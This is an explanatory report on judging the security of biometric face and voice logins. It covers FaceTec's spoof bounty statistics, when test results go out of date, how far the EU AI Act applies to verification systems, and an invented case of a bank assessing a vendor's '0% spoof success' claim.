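FaceTec's bounty programme has at least once found a flaw that the company's certificates didn't reveal. The company's reports record no successful attacks in about 3,300 laboratory attempts in 2018 and 2019, which included photos, videos and masks. In mid-2020, it paid two bounties for attacks that used high-quality video with a slight blur. Video attacks are in the lowest of FaceTec's five difficulty levels. The software had probably changed since the laboratory tests, so the flaw may have been new. FaceTec says it fixed the problem.

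The number of failed attempts is much weaker evidence. FaceTec reported about 110,000 by 2023:

| Level | Attacks | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Photos, videos and flat masks | Over 88,000 |
| 2 | 3D masks costing under $300 | Over 2,000 |
| 3 | Expensive, realistic masks | Over 1,000 |
| 4 | Tampering with the encrypted face data | About 5,000 (estimate) |
| 5 | Virtual cameras and injected video | Over 14,000 |

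About 80% of the attempts were at the simplest level. Biometric Update's *FaceTec triples scope and payout in Spoof Bounty* reports that about 10,000 people had taken part by then, which works out to an average of roughly 11 attempts each. The total doesn't distinguish people who may have held a photo up to their phone a few times and given up, possibly many of the participants, from the few who may have been experts and spent months on it. FaceTec also acknowledges that it can't count attempts to crack the encrypted data offline.

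FaceTec has also changed how it describes the figure. In *NIST 800-63-4.2pd*, a 2024 comment on draft US rules, the company wrote that it had withstood over 150,000 "Bounty Program attacks". Its 2025 summary gives the same number as "lab attacks". The individual laboratory tests listed in that summary add up to only about 5,400 attacks, so the later label is probably a mistake. A buyer who took it literally would think that professionals had made all 150,000 attempts.

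FaceTec also gives a good reason in its comment not to rely on such totals. Once attackers find a method that works, they keep using it, so an average success rate measured beforehand soon becomes meaningless. (FaceTec concludes that NIST should require a success rate of zero, which no finite test could establish.) The same problem applies to the bounty, where thousands of photos failed before somebody thought of blurring the video. Those failures didn't show whether a blurred video would work.

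An unclaimed prize is also weak evidence because a working attack may go unreported or not qualify. In 2023, FaceTec offered $40,000 for an injection attack on one platform. A criminal who could use such an attack to open bank accounts might make more by staying quiet. The rules accept only new, reproducible attacks with a detailed explanation, so a fake that works once in 50 tries may not qualify, although a fraudster with many accounts to try could still use it.

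A bounty would be more informative if the vendor reported how many people spent at least a week on it, what access they had and how close they came to breaking the system. The vendor could also make part of the bounty an adaptive test by giving skilled testers the model and paying them for their time, whether or not they succeed.

### When the evidence expires

Test results go out of date even if the product doesn't change. Temoshok and colleagues observe that login methods usually resist attacks less well as threats evolve. For login codes sent over the telephone network, they require organisations to accept that the risk will probably grow and to plan for a replacement. They don't apply this requirement to face recognition, but a bank could sensibly make the same plan for it.

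A threat model can become outdated quickly. Researchers first published the joint attack on a matcher and PAD in 2025, and others first showed in 2026 that faces built to match many strangers work against modern matchers. A laboratory working in 2024 could have followed every rule of its scheme without trying either attack. Effort ratings also fall as attack tools become cheaper.

In a 2023 criticism of its competitors, FaceTec called a 2017 testing standard obsolete and said certificates based on it gave false security. FaceTec still lists its own 2018 and 2019 results on its website, alongside newer ones. Its summary shows a PAD test of version 6.9.11 in February 2019 and the next, of version 9, in June 2023. For the four years in between, it lists no PAD result for the newer software.

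The following changes should each trigger a retest:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New or retrained matcher or PAD network | PAD, injection and adaptive tests, and honest-user errors |
| Moved threshold | Honest-user errors, success rates for every attack, and the adaptive search |
| New phone model, camera or operating system | PAD and injection tests and honest-user errors on that device |
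| New code between the camera and the server | Injection test |
| New audio codec or telephone route | Countermeasure and adaptive tests on sound sent through it |
| Higher attempt limit or easier fallback | Accounts opened when attackers use everything the product allows |
| New use, such as recovery | Threat model first, then whatever the old one left out |
| Newly published attack or confirmed break-in | That attack, adapted to the product |
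| A year without any of these | A fresh adaptive test and injection test |

The one-year limit is a judgement, and a bank could choose six months for recovery or two years for a low-value service.

If a vendor changes the threshold, the laboratory can rescore its saved samples from photo and mask attacks without inviting anyone back. Rescoring can badly mislead for adaptive attacks, because they usually stop as soon as they succeed. Suppose testers produced fakes that scored 0.71 against a threshold of 0.70. If the vendor raises the threshold to 0.72, all the saved fakes fail and the measured success rate drops to zero, but a real attacker would have continued the search until the score passed 0.72.

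Vendors that release software every few weeks may not be able to pay for a full evaluation each time. They can separate changes to the screen design or translations from changes to the networks, thresholds and capture code, and release the second group less often. A fixed test set such as RobFace can provide a quick check between full evaluations. The contract should require the vendor to announce changes in advance. If a security fix can't wait, the vendor should release it and test afterwards, and the bank should lower its payment limits until the test is done.

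### Does the EU AI Act require any of this?

The European Union's AI Act mentions adversarial examples, which are inputs an attacker computes to make a model fail. According to the European Commission's text of *Article 15*, providers of high-risk AI systems must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control such attacks. They must also state the system's accuracy in its instructions. The article sets no maximum success rate for attacks and prescribes no test, so even products that had to comply could meet its wording in very different ways.

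Most face and voice logins don't have to comply. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, and its entry for remote biometric identification excludes verification systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that a person is who they claim to be (law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text, *Annex 3 High-Risk AI Systems Referred to in Article 6(2)*).

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give phone unlocking, online bank logins and calls to a bank's customer service as examples outside the high-risk category. They explain that verification probably has only a minor effect on people's fundamental rights, compared with systems that can scan crowds without anyone's involvement. That reasoning concerns surveillance and discrimination, and doesn't address fraud, such as a bank customer losing her savings to a deepfake.

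The words "sole purpose" matter when a product does more than verify. In the draft, an airport gate that compares a traveller with their passport photo isn't high-risk, but it becomes remote identification if it also searches a criminal database. Some banking products run similar searches. FaceTec says on its website that its software can search a new customer's face against stored ones to find duplicates and "bad actors".

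Such a search may not make a bank's system high-risk. Identification counts as remote only if it happens without the person's active involvement, and someone taking a selfie for a bank is clearly involved. The draft uses that reasoning to exempt a stadium entrance that checks faces against a list of banned fans. That exemption is hard to reconcile with the airport example, though the Commission may resolve this in the final version. A voice product can also become high-risk under a different entry, for instance if it estimates how angry callers are as well as identifying them.

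The high-risk rules for Annex III apply from 2 December 2027. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that the rules cover systems already in use before that date only if their design later changes significantly. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that standards bodies had published only one of the harmonised standards that providers can use to show compliance, and it covers quality management. A vendor that advertises its face login as "compliant with Article 15" is therefore probably citing a rule that doesn't apply to it, and the Act doesn't yet have a standard test for adversarial examples.

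### One advertisement, from claim to decision

Suppose a vendor advertises a face login as "0% spoof success, ISO compliant", and a bank wants to use it for its phone app, website and account recovery. The vendor, the bank and all the numbers are invented.

**The bank asks what the 0% refers to.** The vendor sends a laboratory's letter from March 2024. Testers made six species of fake for each of 20 people and presented each fake ten times to version 5.1 on one Android phone. None of the 1,200 attempts succeeded. "ISO compliant" means only that the laboratory measured the error rates as ISO/IEC 30107-3 describes, not that the product did well.

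The zero is also weaker evidence than it looks. It comes from only 20 people per species, so the upper 95% confidence bound on the share of vulnerable people is about 14%.

The buyer then asks how often the system rejects honest users. The rate is 3% in the vendor's brochure but 12% in the full report, because the laboratory tested a stricter setting than the one the vendor ships. When the vendor rescores the saved samples at the shipped thresholds, nine of the 1,200 fakes now get through. All nine are paper masks, and they impersonate four of the 20 people in the test. That is 4.5% of the paper mask attempts, but 20% of the people would have lost their accounts within ten tries.

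The vendor now sells version 6.3, which has a new PAD network and also runs on iPhones and in browsers. Nobody has tested it against injection or adaptive attacks. The bank's evidence covers an old version on one phone, at a setting that no customer uses. The bank could reject the product, but the vendor offers to pay for new tests by a laboratory that the bank chooses.

**In the new tests, version 6.3 resists some attacks better than others.** At the shipped thresholds, it rejects 4% of honest logins and accepts three of 1,200 masks, photos and videos. In 25 days, the testers can't inject anything into the phone apps, but they can inject video in the browser with an ordinary virtual webcam. With the injection block switched off, deepfakes open the accounts of seven of 40 volunteers. Testers with the vendor's model open 31 of 100 accounts within five attempts, and testers without it open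 six.

**The bank decides separately for each use.** It accepts the face check in the phone app for payments up to €500, because an attacker would also need the secret key stored on the phone. It limits customers to five attempts. It rejects the browser version because its only defense against deepfakes is a detector that missed seven out of 40. It also rejects the product for account recovery, since the customer may no longer have the phone and six in 100 is too many when an attacker can try thousands of accounts.

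The approval lasts a year, but ends sooner if the vendor changes a network or threshold, or if someone publishes a way around the app's injection block, because the deepfake result shows how much depends on that block. The vendor has to remove "0% spoof success" from the material it gives the bank's customers. It can say instead that version 6.3 accepted three of 1,200 photos, videos and masks on the phones tested, that this figure doesn't cover injected or adaptive attacks, and that the system rejected 4% of honest logins.
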